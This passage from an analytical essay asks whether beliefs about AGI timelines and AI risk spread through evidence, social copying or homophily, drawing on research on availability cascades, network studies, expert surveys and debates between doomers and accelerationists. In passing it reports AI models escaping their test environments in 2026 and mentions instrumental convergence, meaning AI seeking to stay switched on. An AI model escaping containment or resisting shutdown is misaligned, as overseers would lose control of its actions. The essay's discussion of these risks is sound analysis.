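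Clarke's remedy was for people to say whose view they are repeating. One contributor to *Broad Timelines*, on the same forum, goes further and usually gives probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring would make this person's timelines slightly longer, so other people's influence doesn't always increase the sense of urgency. Communities can also go wrong by reflexively rejecting their critics. Another reply to Clarke pointed out that if Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI, people who distrust him may become more confident that it can.

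### Love Canal

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives two more reasons for this kind of copying. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They also care what others think of them, so they may repeat a popular view they don't believe or keep quiet about their doubts. In an availability cascade, each repetition makes a claim easier to recall and more awkward to question, which leads to more repetition.

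Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that developers built around a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Residents became alarmed in the late 1970s, and one of them, Lois Gibbs, worked hard to keep the story in the news, once by taking a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol. Officials agreed to relocate more than 900 families. In 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste sites across the country, and by 1994 it had set aside $13.6 billion for the work. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had proved the contamination was a significant risk to anyone. They call people like Gibbs, who try to set off a cascade, "availability entrepreneurs".

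They chose that case because they thought the fear was exaggerated, but they don't think cascades are always harmful. They write that such campaigns "often produce social benefits" by starting a debate about a neglected problem. Their other examples include the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. The belief that cigarettes cause cancer is true, even if many people adopted it because everyone around them believed it.

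Social pressure discouraged people from believing that AGI could be built for years before it began to encourage them. Shane Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes in 2010. Ben Goertzel gives several reasons why that changed: he helped start an annual AGI conference, which the organisers often coordinated with mainstream ones; DeepMind's founders were willing to use the term "AGI"; and Bostrom's book presented Yudkowsky's ideas in an acceptable form. These things made AGI respectable to discuss, but mostly weren't evidence that anybody could build it. Some of the people who then began to discuss it had probably believed in it all along.

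### Ian, Joey and the bridge

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) explains why it is so hard to tell influence from similarity, using the parents' question of whether a child would jump off a bridge if a friend did. Suppose Joey jumps and his friend Ian follows. Ian may have copied Joey. They may have become friends because they both like thrills, which would be homophily. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them both, so that jumping is the safest thing to do.

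If two friends in San Francisco both become alarmed about AI, an observer can't tell from that alone whether one persuaded the other. Both may be inclined to find such arguments convincing, or both may have just tried the same new model. Keeping one friend from becoming alarmed would prevent the other's alarm only if it came from the first friend's influence.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observation alone can't separate influence from homophily without strong assumptions. Other researchers had argued that influence should make people resemble the friends they name more than those friends resemble them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on one another, and this asymmetry still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

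Copying can also make a personal trait look like a cause. In another simulation, people made a choice at random and then copied their friends, who tended to be similar to them. One choice became associated with one type of person, even though the type had no effect on the choice. Later in the same run, the association reversed. If a survey found that mathematicians worried about AI more than lawyers did, the cause might be something about mathematics, or it might be that mathematicians talk to each other.

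A researcher could measure every relevant trait, but Shalizi and Thomas call this utopian. They also suggest splitting a network into random halves many times and testing whether earlier opinions in one half help predict later opinions in the other. The test might need enormous amounts of data, and nobody seems to have tried it on beliefs about AI.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Without such a study, we can still ask what we would expect to see if people held these beliefs mainly because of evidence, copying or homophily.

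| | When opinion changes | Who changes their mind | People outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | After AI systems succeed or fail at something, and in the direction the result points | People who understand the result, whoever their friends are | They move the same way at about the same time |
| Copying | After someone prominent speaks, even without new facts | People who know many believers but little about the subject | They don't move until the message reaches them |
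| Homophily | Rarely, though the group may grow | Hardly anyone, because new members already agreed | Similar people hold similar views without having met the group |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The first column is also harder to use than it looks, because a small piece of news can break a cascade and change opinion suddenly. A sudden change after an event therefore suggests that people learned something only if the change is about as large as the event justifies.

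### Field's survey of experts

If evidence drives worry about AI, experts who know the arguments should be more worried than those who don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and said how well they knew certain technical terms, but the paper doesn't report anyone's p(doom).

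One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The better people knew it, the less they tended to think that the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Knowledge of the term would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference looks larger on whether we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of the respondents who knew "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

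Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger from AI because they haven't come across the arguments. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. A survey that asks everyone once can't show whether the worry or the reading came first.

Safety researchers alone could also have produced the link. They made up roughly one in ten respondents, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement that risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Knowledge of instrumental convergence was scored from 0 to 4. Suppose that safety researchers scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else and that the standard deviation was 1.4, both invented but plausible figures. The gap between safety researchers and the rest would then create a correlation of about −0.23 by itself,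 even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to tell learning from selection. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of them changed people's answers much. Only 87 people reached this part, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading is very different from years of familiarity. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptical experts would soon worry if somebody explained the argument to them.

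The experts Field surveyed were less divided than the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" suggest. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, which would make the 77% too high.

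### Where the arguments part

People who have only copied a conclusion might struggle to defend it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) examined the reasons that guests gave for their views on AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The study used language models to break down each guest's reasoning into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. A premise could be a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. The study then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points where their arguments became incompatible.

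On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When two arguments clashed, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and only 11% about values, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so people can develop defences as they go, but Yampolskiy answers that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

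If both sides mostly accept the same facts about today's AI, those facts alone can't produce either belief. The two sides disagree about what will happen next, and some of that disagreement will be resolved as AI develops. Koçak and colleagues worry that these disagreements could turn into conflicts of identity, which would be harder to resolve.

The study analyses what people said and makes no claim about why they said it. People can copy a five-step argument from a book, just as they can copy a conclusion from a friend. Also, Fridman's guests can talk about their reasons for hours, so their interviews tell us little about someone who has just added "e/acc" to a profile.

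### Advances or headlines?

The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 behaved roughly as they would if they were following the evidence. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive within about two years. If progress is twice as fast, as METR estimated, those two years become one and the date moves to late 2027, close to the group's new forecast. This calculation is crude, because the earlier forecast presumably already allowed for some acceleration, but the forecasters seem to have moved about as far as METR's estimate justified. They had also pushed their dates back when the news was disappointing. MIT Technology Review reported that believers in AGI did so after OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

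Experts outside these circles have responded to advances too. Field notes that ChatGPT's release changed how researchers in a much larger survey saw progress towards human-level AI. That survey went to thousands of NeurIPS authors, and roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophe a more than 10% chance. So many researchers are unlikely to have got this view from LessWrong, though most would have seen the warnings in the news by then.

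The experts, however, expected AI to take longer than the forums did. *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Either the forecasters on the forums knew more about the pace of AI or they had talked each other into earlier dates. Progress since then has so far been closer to what the forecasters expected, though full automation is a more demanding milestone than the ones they usually forecast.

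Copying is also a poor explanation for why Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI timelines in 2023. He knew as much about the technology as anyone and didn't need the forums' approval. But LeCun had similar knowledge and came to the opposite conclusion, so expertise doesn't lead everyone to the same belief.

The general public follows the technology less closely. Americans' fear of extinction from AI fell between 2023 and 2024 while AI kept improving, and their opinion of AI in general was already getting worse before the models' escapes and Coxon's thread. Press attention and everyday worries, such as jobs and electricity prices, probably explain this pattern better than technical progress or one viral post.

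### Is AGI a conspiracy theory?

Some sceptics think evidence has very little to do with why people adopt these beliefs. Heaven (2025) makes the fullest case in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published by MIT Technology Review. He argues that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a hidden truth for believers to uncover and a hope of rescue from the horrors of the world. He writes that AGI "just about checks all those boxes".

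AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can show that it isn't coming. Even Goertzel, who doubts that language models will become AGI, told Heaven that "you can't prove it's not true". When GPT-5 disappointed believers, they changed the date they expected AGI to arrive but still believed it would. Heaven compares this with a community in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. Jeremy Cohen, who studied the community, found that when members died, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong.

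The belief is also flattering and profitable. People who think AGI is possible can see themselves as helping to bring a new kind of mind into being. A senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from high-paying trading firms, and if it were nearer, there would be no point in hiring them.

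Other writers compare belief in AGI with religion. The title of Lindsay (2025), *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, refers to eschatology, the part of a religion that deals with the end of the world. Lindsay finds the "white hot" excitement about AGI suspicious, particularly when definitions of AGI are "all over the map". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot sees the warnings about AI as an old story of chaos followed by peace, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

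These comparisons explain why some believers keep their faith after a predicted date proves wrong, chant "Feel the AGI!" and treat doubters as people who haven't yet seen the light. People have also predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong every time, which is a good reason to be sceptical of new predictions.

Thelot's conclusion doesn't follow, though. Stories about a flood that destroys the world are ancient too, but a town below a cracked dam should still listen to its engineers. The history of a belief can help us decide how much weight to give to the number of people who hold it, but we have to examine the evidence for the belief itself to find out whether it is true. Heaven is more careful than Thelot on this point, saying that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that he doesn't mean to dismiss what researchers have achieved.

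His complaint that nothing counts against the belief is partly right. Forecasters moved their AGI dates later after GPT-5 and earlier after METR's report, while the Arizona immortals treated every death as support for what they already thought. But the forecasters' changes didn't threaten the central claim, because a believer can always expect AGI a little later. A sceptic can similarly dismiss each new ability as not real intelligence. David Krueger, who told Heaven that AGI was maybe five years away, said the article of faith was the idea that it won't happen.

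Events in 2026 have also made part of the article out of date. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology, told Heaven in 2025 that there was no real evidence that AGI was just around the corner. Since then, models have escaped from their test environments, and METR has guessed that AI itself accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Neither development shows that a superintelligence is certain to arrive or would kill anyone, but people can now measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which was a central part of what Heaven called a myth.

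Even so, people can interpret the same event very differently. Field found that experts' answers clustered around two views: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. LeCun attributed the escapes to leaky test environments, which are what someone would check first if a tool went wrong. Someone who already thinks of AI as an agent will be more interested in what the models did once they were out.

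### The same tests for accelerationism

Comparisons with religion fit accelerationism at least as well. Andreessen's manifesto lists patron saints, and the e/acc founders promise a future among the stars to a civilisation that follows the "will of the universe". Their claim that nobody can stop technological growth is about as hard to refute as the claim that AGI is always coming.

The two beliefs also share origins. According to Lawfare, the writer Adam Becker argues that Yudkowsky, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil created one loose vision long before ChatGPT. In the hopeful version, people use AI to turn stars into resources, and in the fearful one, AI uses people as the resources. If these origins discredited the fear, they would discredit the hope too. People who warn about AI may also have helped accelerate it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably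 done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.

The timing of e/acc's rise suggests that attention mattered more than new evidence. The name is older than ChatGPT, and it became famous through the fight over OpenAI's board and the unmasking of Beff Jezos, neither of which provided evidence about the benefits of AI. If Bayeslord was right that many of the people who joined already held these beliefs, homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, explains why they joined fairly well.

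The older belief that technology makes people richer and healthier has much stronger support, including two centuries of evidence. Many economists who have never heard of e/acc accept it. But that evidence concerns technology in general, and the polls suggest that few Americans have concluded from it that AI companies should go faster.

Field's survey also suggests that what experts in both camps want may influence what they believe. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, giving the statement an average of 3.4 out of 5. Those who never wanted anyone to build AGI gave it 1.8. Some people may want AGI because they think it is controllable, but others may think it is controllable because they want it, even though wanting it doesn't make an off switch work. People who want a ban may likewise think AGI is uncontrollable because they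 oppose it. Field tested how well experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety, but nobody seems to have run a matching survey on whether the most worried experts know the economics of innovation.

In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls the idea in Kuran and Sunstein's paper the most important he has come across in 20 years. He writes that a start-up founder is an availability entrepreneur just as an activist is, and admits that he is trying to start a cascade about cascades. He warns that the size of a cascade doesn't show how important its topic is. By that rule, critics can't dismiss techno-optimism merely because it is fashionable in Silicon Valley, and Andreessen can't dismiss warnings about AI merely because people have campaigned to spread them, as he did in his manifesto.
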